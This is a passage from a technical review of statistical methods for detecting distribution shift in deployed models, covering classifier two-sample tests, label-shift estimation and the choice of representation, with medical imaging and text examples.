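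Part of this loss comes from scoring each prediction only as right or wrong, so a case that the classifier assigns to the new data with 51% confidence counts as much as one it assigns with 99%. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the probabilities themselves, which approximates the likelihood ratio test, the most powerful test when both distributions are known. Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021), in *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, trained a continuous score on one part of the data and compared its mean between the held-out old and new data. Their test matched or exceeded the power of MMD.

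The AutoML paper extends this approach to ordinary machine-learning software. It proves that training with the usual squared error, or with log loss for equal samples, leads to the score with the highest power. An analyst can thus leave the choice of model to a program that tries many and combines the best. In experiments with 33 simulated shifts on each of two image collections, the same classifiers detected more shifts with their probabilities than with yes-or-no answers:

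| Images per sample | Yes-or-no answers | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 19% |
| 50 | 31% | 38% |
| 500 | 51% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 87% |

Continuous scores cost nothing extra, so there is little reason to test plain accuracy.

Cross-fitting recovers some of the data lost to the split. The analyst trains one classifier on each half and scores every case with the classifier that did not train on it, so every case counts in the test. But each half then influences the other's scores, so the binomial p-value is no longer valid. Chen and Lei prove that a cross-fitted test based on the ranks of the scores is valid in large samples if replacing one training case barely changes the classifier. They designed the test to compare real outcomes with outcomes simulated from a model, so their proof covers two samples that share the same inputs.

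Random forests can also avoid splitting the data into training and test sets. A random forest combines many decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the data, so any given case is left out of the training of about a third of the trees. Hediger and colleagues classify each case using only those trees, which lets every case serve for both training and testing. They compute the p-value with a permutation test. In their simulations, this method had substantially more power than splitting the data.

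The gain from cross-fitting varies. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) places it among the procedures with the highest statistical power in a general comparison of ways to split data. *T-Cal* (2022), which tests whether a model's stated probabilities are accurate, found no significant improvement from cross-fitting.

If the analyst can specify the likely difference and a powerful test for it exists, Kim and colleagues recommend that test, especially when data are scarce. They recommend a flexible classifier when the data are abundant and structured, as with images, and nobody can say in advance what will change. Hediger and colleagues say their random forest test does well when individual features have shifted, even if only a few of many have, but kernel tests such as MMD may be better at detecting changes in the relations between features.

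### Which cases and features have changed

MMD reduces the comparison to one number, while a domain classifier also gives each held-out case a probability of coming from the new data. The cases with the highest probabilities show what is new about the batch. A clinician who looks through the top twenty scans may immediately recognise a new implant or a badly positioned detector.

Rabanser and colleagues used this ranking on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The tests detected a shift between its training and test images, which researchers had assumed came from the same distribution. Many of the images that the domain classifier found most distinctive were sixes. The training sixes leaned slightly to the right, and the test sixes were more open and centred. A separate comparison of the sixes confirmed the shift, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but it did not harm a model that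 reads digits.

With many classifiers, an analyst can also see which features help separate the old data from the new. Hediger and colleagues drew 300 cases from each of two five-dimensional normal distributions that differed only in the correlation between the last two features. A random forest detected the difference with a p-value of 0.0099, and its importance scores singled out those two features. In a hospital, such a result could point to two tables that a software update had misaligned.

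The ranking is meaningful only if the test result is significant, because a classifier trained on two identical distributions still ranks cases and features. Importance scores can also miss features that have shifted. If a new scanner changes both brightness and contrast, the classifier may use only one of them to recognise the new images.

### Adversarial validation and trivial differences

Practitioners in industry call this method adversarial validation. Monitoring teams often skip the p-value and raise an alarm when the domain classifier's AUROC exceeds a fixed threshold. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records, with logistic regression as the domain classifier and a threshold of 0.6. With no shift, the monitor raised an alarm on an average of 3 days out of 30 with batches of 50, on 1 day with batches of 100, and almost never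 with batches of 250 or more. When Singh shifted people's ages by up to 20 years, the monitor detected the change on at most 46% of the affected days.

Part of the problem, as with the population stability index, is that the threshold does not depend on the batch size. In the clinic, the best possible AUROC after the retirement home opens is exactly 0.60. A monitor with a threshold of 0.6 would miss this shift in about half of all batches, however large they were. A permutation test on the AUROC would adapt the threshold to the data.

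A strong classifier has the opposite problem, because it can separate the samples by a difference that is irrelevant to the model. If the records include the date of admission, every deployment case has a later date than every reference case. The domain classifier is then right every time, and the monitor raises an alarm every day from the first. Patient numbers that count upwards and software version numbers have the same effect. The alarm is correct, since the distributions do not overlap and TV is 1, but it is useless. The date can also hide a real fault, such as wrong potassium values. These cannot improve a classifier that already separates the samples perfectly, so the fault may never appear in its rankings.

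Analysts can delete a date column before training the classifier, but such clues are harder to remove from images, because a hospital's marker in the corner of a scan or the traces of a new compression format are part of the pixels. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used two-sample tests to judge how realistic computer-generated photographs were. On raw pixels, all of their tests, including MMD, separated real from generated images almost perfectly, regardless of how good the images looked, because the generators had left a faint checkerboard pattern. When the researchers replaced the pixels with features from a network trained on natural photographs, the test results distinguished good generators from poor ones. A hospital can filter its scans in the same way, but it may also filter out image noise that harms its diagnostic model, and the test would then miss that noise.

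## What do a model's own predictions reveal about a change in class frequencies?

The hospital's diagnostic model already filters each scan, keeping much of what matters for the diagnosis and discarding much of the rest. Its output is a single yes or no, or a single probability, which is far easier to compare than 50,000 pixels. Lipton and colleagues proposed testing whether these predictions have the same distribution in the reference sample and the deployment batch. They called this black-box shift detection (BBSD) because the analyst needs only the model's outputs. If only the class frequencies have changed, the predictions are enough to detect the change and estimate its size.

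### Why predictions follow class frequencies

Let ŷ be the model's prediction for a case with true outcome y. Lipton and colleagues proved that under label shift, the distribution of ŷ changes if and only if the class frequencies change. The proof also requires that every outcome in the deployment batch occurs in the reference sample, and that the model's confusion matrix C is invertible. This matrix records the model's right and wrong answers on reference cases:

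C_ij = p(ŷ = i, y = j)

Each entry is the share of reference cases that have outcome j and for which the model predicts i.

The model bases its prediction only on the inputs x. Under label shift, pneumonia patients look the same as before, so the model flags the same share of them as before. In symbols, q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y), where p again stands for the reference sample and q for deployment. The share of deployment cases for which the model predicts i is therefore

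q(ŷ = i) = Σ_j p(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j) = Σ_j C_ij w_j

where the class weight w_j = q(y = j) / p(y = j) is the factor by which outcome j has become more common. If μ is the vector of all the shares q(ŷ = i), then μ = Cw.

With no shift, every weight is 1, so the predictions in the reference sample have the distribution C**1**, where **1** is a vector of ones. If the distribution of predictions has not changed, then Cw = C**1**. Because C is invertible, w = **1**, so the class frequencies have not changed. Conversely, if w = **1**, then μ = C**1** and the predictions keep their distribution.

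The same equation provides an estimator of the weights:

w = C⁻¹μ

The hospital calculates C from the reference sample, where it knows the outcomes, and μ from the deployment batch, where it has only predictions. The model may be inaccurate or biased, as long as it makes the same mistakes at the same rates as before. Lipton and colleagues later found a forerunner of this method in a 1966 epidemiology paper on imperfect screening tests.

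### From 48% flagged to 40% ill

Suppose a pneumonia model has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, so it flags 90% of ill patients and clears 80% of healthy ones. In the reference sample, 20% of patients are ill. The confusion matrix is then:

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Cleared | 0.02 | 0.64 |

The model flags 18% + 16% = 34% of reference patients. In the deployment batch it flags 48%, so μ = (0.48, 0.52). Solving μ = Cw gives weights of 2 for illness and 0.75 for health, and the estimated prevalence is 2 × 20% = 40%. With two classes, a simpler formula gives the same result:

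prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.48 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.4

The raw count would lead the hospital to overestimate the prevalence. It would also lead the hospital to underestimate the increase, because the flagged share has risen by only 14 percentage points while the prevalence has risen by 20.

The model's mistakes also weaken the test. In a batch of 100 patients with 48 flagged instead of the expected 34, the chi-squared statistic is 8.7, well above the threshold of 3.84. If the hospital knew the diagnoses and counted 40 ill patients instead of the expected 20, the statistic would be 25. A better model weakens the test less. In experiments by Lipton and colleagues, the test gained power as they trained the classifier for longer.

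An estimate of the prevalence is useful beyond the alarm, because the hospital can use it to correct the model without retraining. If the model gives a patient a 30% probability of pneumonia, the corrected probability is

(2 × 0.3) / (2 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.7) = 53%

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured the benefit of a similar correction on 30 medical image tasks. They varied the class frequencies of the deployment data until the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. Without correction, the models' probabilities became less accurate as the shift grew. When they recalibrated the models using the new class frequencies, the probabilities remained accurate, and the error rate fell by an average of 25%. In their workflow, the class frequencies can come from medical records, epidemiological studies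 or an estimator. Among 53 papers that used the same datasets, Godau and colleagues found only one that mentioned recalibration.

### Why a nearly singular matrix inflates the error

The two-class formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is the share of ill patients the model flags minus the share of healthy patients it flags. For the pneumonia model this is 0.7, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of 1.4 points in the estimated prevalence. In a batch of 500, the standard error is about 2.2 points for the flagged share and about 3.2 points for the estimated prevalence.

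A model with a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.5 flags ill and healthy patients almost equally often. The divisor is then 0.05, so the same 2.2 points become 45. If the model flagged both groups at the same rate, C would be singular, and the predictions would contain no information about the prevalence.

With more classes, the smallest singular value of C, σ_min, takes the place of this divisor. It is the smallest factor by which C scales the length of any vector. When it is close to zero, some change in the class frequencies hardly alters the predictions, and chance variation in the batch can look like a large shift of that kind. Lipton and colleagues proved that, with enough reference cases and with high probability,

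‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (K / σ_min²) (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

where ŵ is the estimate, n and m are the numbers of reference and deployment cases, k is the number of classes and K is a constant. Halving σ_min thus quadruples the bound.

Even a perfect model has a small σ_min if one class is rare, because σ_min cannot exceed the reference frequency of the rarest class. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a reference sample of 10,000 contains about ten of them, too few to estimate the model's sensitivity reliably. If developers can choose which cases to label, Lipton and colleagues advise collecting equal numbers from every class.

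If a model never predicts a rare class, C has a row of zeros and is singular. Using the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers often solves this, as does merging classes the model cannot distinguish. Chance can also push the estimate outside the possible range. If the pneumonia model flags only 15% of a batch, which is less than its false-positive rate, the estimated prevalence is −7%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero.

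When the outcome is continuous, even unlimited unlabeled data may not be enough to identify its distribution. In *Survival analysis under label shift*, Zong, Ma and Van Keilegom (2025) construct a case in which two different distributions of survival times produce exactly the same distribution of inputs.

Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, stabilise the estimate by pulling it towards no shift. They work with the change in the weights, θ = w − 1, and the change in the predictions, b = μ − C1. With estimates Ĉ and b̂ from the data, they choose the θ that minimises

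‖Ĉθ − b̂‖ + Δ‖θ‖

The penalty Δ grows with the uncertainty in the confusion matrix, so a small reference sample pulls the estimate of θ more strongly towards zero. A factor λ between 0 and 1 then scales θ, giving w = 1 + λθ. In the pneumonia example, θ = (1, −0.25) before any penalty. With λ = 0.5, the weights are 1.5 and 0.875, and the estimated prevalence is 30% instead of 40%.

For large batches and large shifts in collections of small images, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues report errors in the weights about ten times smaller than those of earlier methods. *Regularized* estimates remain in wide use, and *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark for adapting models to new data, estimates class frequencies this way by default. In monitoring, however, the method will understate a real epidemic when the batch is small.

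### Maximum likelihood and the need for calibration

Matrix inversion uses only how often the model makes each prediction. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker had published a method in 2002 that uses the probability for each patient. It is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two calculations. Let f_j(x) be the model's probability of outcome j for a patient with inputs x, p_j the reference frequency of that outcome, and q_j the current estimate of its new frequency, which starts at p_j. The algorithm first adjusts every patient's probabilities:

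adjusted f_j(x) = (q_j / p_j) f_j(x) / Σ_i (q_i / p_i) f_i(x)

It then averages the adjusted probabilities over the batch to get a new q_j, and repeats both calculations until the estimates settle.

In the pneumonia example, 53% of flagged reference patients and 3% of cleared ones are ill. If the model gives exactly these probabilities, the first average over the batch is 0.48 × 53% + 0.52 × 3% = 27%. The next rounds give 32%, 36% and 38%, and the estimate converges on 40%.

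The algorithm looks for the class weights that make the batch most probable, which means maximising

Σ_x log Σ_j w_j f_j(x)

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar proved that this function is concave, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at an inferior solution (*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, 2019).

Both methods give 40% here because the model uses only two probabilities. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) showed that matrix inversion is roughly equivalent to maximum likelihood with very coarse probabilities, where every flagged patient gets the same value. A patient with a predicted 99% chance of being ill then counts the same as one with a 51% chance. In the paper's experiments, maximum likelihood with the full probabilities had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than matrix inversion.

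This advantage depends on calibration. Among patients to whom the model gives an 80% probability of pneumonia, for example, 80% should have it. Suppose the model gives flagged patients a probability of 80% when only 53% of them are ill, but correctly gives cleared patients 3%. In a stable batch where 34% of patients are flagged and 20% are ill, the EM algorithm then estimates a prevalence of 34%. An alarm based on this estimate would falsely signal an epidemic, and collecting more data would not correct the error.

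Garg and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true weights as the batch grows if the model is calibrated for all classes jointly and its confusion matrix, computed from probabilities, is invertible. Neural networks are usually not calibrated after training. Alexandari and colleagues therefore recalibrate them on held-out reference cases with

f_j(x) = exp(z_j/T + b_j) / Σ_i exp(z_i/T + b_i)

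where z_j is the network's raw score for outcome j. The temperature T corrects general overconfidence, and the offsets b_j correct a tendency to favour particular classes. The usual method, temperature scaling, has no offsets. On CIFAR-10, with a severe shift and 8,000 images each for calibration and testing, the median squared errors of the estimated weights, in thousandths, were:

| Estimator | No calibration | Temperature only | Temperature and offsets |
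|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inversion | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| Regularised inversion | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| EM | 7.95 | 6.93 | 0.22 |

The EM algorithm went from worst to best, and nearly all of the improvement came from the offsets. Results for the two matrix methods hardly changed, since they already estimate the model's biases from the confusion matrix.

Results on retinal photographs were less uniform. Alexandari and colleagues tested a model for diabetic eye disease after changing the share of healthy patients from 73% to either 90% or 50%. With 500 calibration images, the EM algorithm outperformed the regularised method after the shift to 90% only when calibration included offsets. After the shift to 50%, it did better even without calibration. With 1,500 images, correcting the model with the calibrated EM estimate raised its accuracy by about four percentage points after either shift.

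They also recommend replacing p_j in the algorithm with the model's average probability on the reference sample. For the overconfident pneumonia model, this average is 29%. In a stable batch, the algorithm starts and ends at 29%, so it correctly detects no change even though 29% is not the true prevalence.

### Estimators that update case by case

Two recent methods update their estimate of the class frequencies after each case. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) first accepts the model's most confident predictions and counts the classes among them. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, adjusts each prediction using the current class frequencies, and adds the most probable class to the count. A final pass adjusts every prediction using the resulting frequencies. The method needs the whole batch from the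 start because it sorts the cases by confidence.

On CIFAR-10, with a moderate shift and 2,500 images for calibration with offsets, its mean squared error was 0.00057, compared with 0.00123 for the EM algorithm and 0.00147 for the regularised matrix method. Without calibration, the regularised method usually did better than the other two.

More accurate class frequencies did not always make the model more useful. Zhang and colleagues found that, under the most severe shifts, correcting the predictions raised overall accuracy but lowered the average share of cases recognised in each class. The correction makes the model less likely to predict classes that have become rare. In a hospital, the corrected model could therefore be more accurate overall but miss more patients with uncommon diseases.

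Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, designed a method for cases that arrive one at a time. It represents uncertainty about the class frequencies with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard probability distribution over proportions that add up to one. After each new case, the method updates both its frequency estimates and the distribution's parameters. The computation per case grows with the number of classes but not with the number of earlier cases.

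Hu and Barria measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and true class frequencies. The batch version of their estimator reduced this divergence by up to 40% compared with earlier methods, and the online version reduced it by up to 12%. The online version was slightly worse than the best earlier batch method when the training classes were only mildly unbalanced. On a collection with 100 classes, it needs about 1,500 to 2,000 cases to settle, and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it needs 10,000 or more. Bigger steps make it respond faster but reduce its accuracy.

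### The same 48% from a different cause

All these estimators assume label shift, and the flagged share alone cannot confirm it. If the prevalence stays at 20% but a new scanner lowers the specificity to 0.625, the model still flags 90% of ill patients and now also flags 37.5% of healthy ones. The total is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 37.5% = 48%, exactly as in the epidemic:

| | Prevalence | Specificity | Flagged | Flagged patients who are ill | Accuracy |
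|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 0.8 | 34% | 53% | 82% |
| Epidemic | 40% | 0.8 | 48% | 75% | 84% |
| New scanner | 20% | 0.625 | 48% | 38% | 68% |

The detector raises the same alarm in both cases, although accuracy rises slightly in one and falls sharply in the other. The matrix estimator gives a prevalence of 40% both times. If the hospital used that figure to correct the model after changing scanners, the correction would raise every patient's predicted probability of pneumonia and flag even more healthy people.

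Changes in prevalence and sensitivity can also cancel out in the share of patients flagged. If the prevalence doubles to 40% while the sensitivity falls to 0.55, the model flags 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 34% of patients, as before. It now misses 45% of pneumonia cases and its accuracy has dropped to 70%, but a test on the flagged share has no power to detect the change.

Lipton and colleagues point out that the distribution of a fixed model's predictions can change only if the inputs have changed. An alarm from BBSD is therefore evidence that the inputs have shifted, even without the label-shift assumption, but it doesn't identify the kind of shift. To check the assumption, they suggest weighting the reference cases with the estimated class weights and using MMD to compare them with the deployment batch.

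The comparison has to include more than yes-or-no predictions. In the scanner example, weighting the reference cases reproduces the 48% exactly, because the weights are calculated to match it. The images would still differ, because the weighted reference sample would contain twice as many pneumonia scans as it should, all from the old scanner.

### Identifying the type of shift in medical images

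Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, turned this kind of check into a procedure that distinguishes prevalence shift, covariate shift and a mixture of both. It combines the diagnostic model's outputs with embeddings, the vectors a neural network uses to represent images. The embeddings come from a separate network trained on images without diagnostic labels, so it retains details that the diagnostic model may ignore. They used both because tests on outputs were better at detecting changes in prevalence, while tests on embeddings were better at detecting changes in scanner or patient sex.

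The procedure first checks for a shift with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the model's probabilities for each class and an MMD permutation test on the embeddings, applying a Bonferroni correction across all the tests. If none is significant, it reports no shift.

After an alarm, the procedure finds class weights that make the batch match the reference class frequencies, and uses them to estimate the new prevalence. It then resamples the reference sample to match that prevalence and repeats the tests. If the embeddings no longer differ, it reports a prevalence shift. If they still differ, it concludes that there is a covariate shift and uses the outputs to check whether prevalence has changed too. If the outputs differed before the resampling but not after, it reports a mixed shift. Otherwise it reports covariate shift alone.

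Roschewitz and colleagues tested the procedure on four datasets:

- RSNA Pneumonia, a set of chest X-rays that radiologists had relabelled for signs of pneumonia.
- PadChest, a larger set of chest X-rays from two scanners, also with pneumonia as the diagnosis.
- EMBED, American mammograms from six scanners, with four classes of breast density.
- RETINA, photographs of the eye from three public collections in different countries, with diabetic eye disease as the diagnosis. Some came from phones.

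They created shifts by resampling the test images. To simulate a change of scanner, for example, they altered the share of images from each scanner. The reference samples contained 1,000 to 4,000 images, and they repeated every experiment 200 times. A result counted as correct only if the procedure identified the right type of shift.

| Shift | Images in the batch | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
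| Prevalence, average | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence, average | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or collection, average | 500 (EMBED: 1,000) | 89% |
| Prevalence and sex, RSNA | 1,000 | 97% |
| Prevalence and sex, PadChest | 1,000 | 75% |
| Prevalence and scanner, PadChest | 1,000 | 77% |
| Prevalence and scanner, EMBED | 1,000 | 79% |
| Prevalence and collection, RETINA | 1,000 | 100% |

When only the share of women changed, accuracy exceeded 90% on both chest datasets with 500 images, except at one level of shift. RETINA was the easiest dataset, probably because its three collections differ visibly in image quality. The procedure identified changes in RETINA's mix of collections every time with 250 images.

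The procedure was least accurate on mixed shifts in PadChest and EMBED, where it misidentified roughly one in four or five even in batches of 1,000. This is partly because its decision rule treats a non-significant result as evidence that a difference has gone. In a small batch, a subtle scanner effect may not reach significance after the adjustment, and the procedure then reports a pure prevalence shift. Larger batches reduce this error, and accuracy on mixed shifts did rise with batch size.

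Another problem is that the prevalence estimate assumes label shift, which is the very assumption the procedure is meant to test. With yes-or-no predictions, the procedure would give the wrong result in the scanner example. The estimated prevalence would be 40%, the adjusted outputs would match, and the embeddings would still differ, so the procedure would report a mixed shift although the prevalence had not changed. Using the full range of probabilities helps, since a new scanner often distorts them in ways that no mixture of ill and healthy reference patients can reproduce, though this is not guaranteed.

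The tests raised false alarms in about 5% of stable batches, as intended, except on EMBED, where the test on outputs raised somewhat more. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute the extra alarms to the very unequal sizes of the density classes, which made small batches vary by chance.

The experiments covered only the types of shift the procedure can identify, so they did not include concept shift. The procedure reports both a new scanner and a new patient population as covariate shift, so a hospital would need records of age, sex and equipment to tell them apart.

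## Should the test run on raw inputs, embeddings or model outputs?

A two-sample test compares lists of numbers, and the monitoring team chooses which numbers represent each scan. The team can use the pixels, the model's predictions or an intermediate representation such as an embedding. This choice determines which changes the test can detect.

A representation is a function r that turns an input x into a vector r(x), usually a much shorter one. If the distribution of inputs has not changed, neither has the distribution of r(x), so testing r(x) instead of x causes no extra false alarms, provided that the team fixed r without using the cases it will compare. But the test can miss a shift, because many different inputs share the same short vector, and a change that only swaps such inputs for one another leaves the distribution of r(x) unchanged. Rabanser and colleagues concede that such shifts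 are trivial to construct, but expect them to be very rare unless somebody is trying to fool the test.

Suppose a record has two independent laboratory values, A with a standard deviation of 10 and B with a standard deviation of 1, and a faulty analyser raises B by 3. A test on B alone would usually raise an alarm after a single patient. If the team reduces the record to the one direction in which patients vary most, only A remains, and the test cannot detect the fault. If the team adds the two values instead, the fault shifts the sum by 3, but the sum has a standard deviation of about 10. A test for a change in the mean would then need about 43 patients for an even chance of an alarm.

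Reducing the number of dimensions can also make a shift easier to detect. Reddi and colleagues' approximation gives an MMD² of 0.00037 for a shift of one standard deviation in 1,000 dimensions. If a 32-dimensional representation preserves the whole shift and leaves out only noise, MMD² rises about 30-fold to 0.011, while chance fluctuations grow less than sixfold.

### Eight representations, ten simulated shifts

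Rabanser and colleagues compared the options available in 2019 on two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Besides raw pixels, they used these representations:

- Principal components, the 32 weighted sums of pixels that capture the most variation. On CIFAR-10 they account for about 80% of the variance, and a shift confined to the remaining 20% is lost.
- Random projections, 32 weighted sums with random weights, most of them zero. They favour no direction, so they keep a little of everything.
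- Autoencoders, networks that compress an image to 32 numbers from which a second network tries to reconstruct it. Training minimises the reconstruction error, which favours large structures over small details. One version had no training at all and worked like a more complicated random projection.
- The outputs of a ten-class image classifier, either as probabilities ("softmax outputs") or as the predicted class alone.
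- The output of a domain classifier.

For most of these they ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each dimension with a Bonferroni correction, and separately an MMD test on all dimensions together. Predicted classes called for a chi-squared test and the domain classifier for a binomial test. They simulated ten kinds of shift, mostly affecting 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned, in batches of 10 to 10,000, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. With the significance level at 0.05, the tests on single dimensions detected these shares of the shifts:

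| Representation | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Random projections | 15% | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Trained autoencoder | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Softmax outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted class only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
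| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Softmax outputs did best at every batch size. Keeping only the predicted class roughly halved the detection rate at 100 images, so much of the evidence of shift was in the confidence of the predictions.

The ranking was different with MMD. The untrained autoencoder led with 43% at 100 images and 61% at 1,000, the largest batch tested with MMD, while softmax outputs reached 35% and 50%. This is probably because a good classifier's probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test depends only on the order of the values, so a general drop from 0.9999 to 0.99 counts as much as a larger one, whereas a Gaussian kernel treats the two numbers as almost the same. The best representation therefore depends on the test used.

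The averages conceal large differences between shifts. These are the detection rates for softmax outputs:

| Simulated shift | 100 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 3% | 10% |
| Medium noise | 13% | 37% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 100% |
| Slight rotation, displacement and zoom | 30% | 93% |
| Medium rotation, displacement and zoom | 67% | 100% |
| Strong rotation, displacement and zoom | 70% | 100% |
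| Adversarial changes, designed to mislead the classifier | 43% | 90% |
| Fewer images of one class | 7% | 70% |
| Fewer images of one class, half of all images distorted | 93% | 100% |
| Images of one class only, some distorted | 100% | 100% |

With 100 images, the tests detected 14% of small shifts, 38% of medium ones and 82% of large ones. At the same batch size, they detected 25% of shifts that affected a tenth of the images and 64% of those that affected all of them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods for finding single outliers may be more suitable when only a tenth of the images are affected.

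The poor result for a missing class is surprising, because tests on outputs were invented to detect changes in class frequencies, but the small size of the shift explains most of it. When every image of one class in ten disappears, the distribution of that class's predicted probability moves by only about 0.1. After a Bonferroni correction for ten classes, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test requires a gap of about 0.17 in a batch of 100 images, and a gap of 0.1 becomes significant only at around 300 images. The detection rate was 7% at 200 images and 33% at 500, which is consistent with the test detecting complete removal of the class but not partial removal.

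An overall rate such as 47% also depends on which shifts the experimenters chose to simulate. Most of these ten disturb the shapes that a classifier relies on, and one is a direct attack on the classifier, so the set favours tests on the classifier's outputs. A set of shifts that didn't affect those outputs would have given a different ranking.

### Real shifts without harm

Rabanser and colleagues also tested unaltered data, such as the official split of MNIST, whose two parts differ in their sixes. In COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from all sides, they used the views from 0° to 175° as the reference sample and those from 180° to 355° as the deployment batch. The tests detected this shift and found none when the views were randomly mixed. But the classifier recognised the objects just as well from behind as from the front, so the shift was benign.

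To distinguish such cases from harmful ones, the paper proposes a heuristic in which an expert labels a few examples that the domain classifier ranks as most typical of the new data, and the team checks the model's accuracy on them. In the experiments, labelling 0.1% to 1% of the examples was enough to approximate the true accuracy well. The heuristic correctly marked medium distortions of MNIST as harmful and the change in the sixes as harmless. However, the labelled examples are not a random sample. If a tenth of the scans are distorted, the expert will mainly see those, and the result will overstate the drop in accuracy across the whole batch.

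### Embeddings from general image models

In 2019 the natural choice was a representation trained on the monitored data. Teams can now run the test on embeddings from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data for many later uses. Many of these networks learn without labels ("self-supervised" training), for instance by matching two altered copies of the same picture.

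Roschewitz and colleagues measured how much this choice matters before they built their procedure for identifying shifts. On the same medical images, they compared tests on the diagnostic model's outputs with MMD tests on embeddings from several networks: one with random weights, the diagnostic model itself, one trained to classify everyday photographs, and self-supervised networks trained on either everyday photographs or medical images.

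Tests on outputs detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of women among chest X-ray patients, no better than their false-alarm rate. On mammograms, with 250 examinations per batch, they detected 25% of the changes in the mix of scanners. Tests on every embedding except the random one detected at least 80%. But with 1,000 images, tests on outputs were much better at detecting changes in prevalence than tests on embeddings, which found fewer than half of them on average.

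How the embedding network was trained also mattered. In one chest X-ray collection, tests on embeddings from the diagnostic model and the photograph classifier missed a drop in the share of women from 44% to 25%, even with large batches. Tests on self-supervised embeddings detected 85% of the changes in patient sex with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. Networks trained on everyday photographs did at least as well as those trained on medical images, so a hospital may not need to train its own.

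Another reason to avoid a home-made encoder is that an autoencoder trained at one hospital fits a narrow range of images and becomes unreliable when they change. If the hospital retrains it, every vector changes, and the old reference sample is no longer comparable with new batches. In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) replaced the autoencoder in their earlier chest X-ray monitor with a fixed foundation model, which avoids this. Because the fixed model describes only the general appearance of an image, they also monitor the diagnostic model's outputs to catch changes relevant to the task.

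The choice of test makes a large difference even when the representation is fixed. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to two others. The smallest network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on one of these. Using that network's embeddings in windows of 16 images, the Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, detected the shift nearly every time, while a method based on the Hellinger distance often missed it. These rates cover only shifted windows, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%. Single-image scores computed from the same network separated old images from new ones with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.77.

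### Text

Text has no raw numeric values like an image's pixels, so every test needs a constructed representation. An older one, TF-IDF, weights each word by how often it occurs in a document and how rare it is elsewhere. In *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction*, Sodar and Sekseria (2023) compared 15,000 news articles that excluded sport with batches of 5,000 to which they added varying amounts of sports news. MMD on TF-IDF vectors detected the sports news, but its average p-value was also 0.00 when there was none. A valid test's p-values average about 0.5 on stable data. The experiment was small, with five repetitions. The most likely cause of the false alarms is that the team fitted the representation to the reference articles, which made new articles look different. Rabanser and colleagues avoided this by fitting their representations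 on one set of images and drawing the reference sample from another.

Embeddings from language models do not need to be fitted to the local data. In *ASK-NN* (2026), most two-sample tests on these embeddings could distinguish human texts from GPT-4 texts at moderate sample sizes. The paper's own test had an unreliable false-alarm rate with its standard formula, but a permutation test corrected this. In *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026), three related tests on embedded oncology notes had 83% power at a sample size of 1,500 and a false-alarm rate of about 6%.

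The second paper also notes that different texts can have the same embedding, so a characteristic kernel guarantees only that the test will detect any difference between the distributions of embeddings, given enough samples. Two sets of clinical notes that differ in a few doses or negations may have almost identical embeddings.

A single distance also doesn't show what has changed in the language. In *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023) divided drift into changes in vocabulary, sentence structure and the meaning of words in context, and used measures of all three to predict a model's accuracy on new kinds of text. They compared these measures with distances between embeddings from the fine-tuned model. When a model trained on telephone conversations was applied to fiction, its accuracy fell from 87.9% to 84.1%. The three measures together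 predicted the accuracy on fiction to within 0.9 percentage points, while the prediction from embedding distance was off by 7.2 points. But embedding distance was much better at ranking individual examples by how likely the model was to get them right, with an AUROC of 0.70 against 0.53. The same pattern held across their other datasets.

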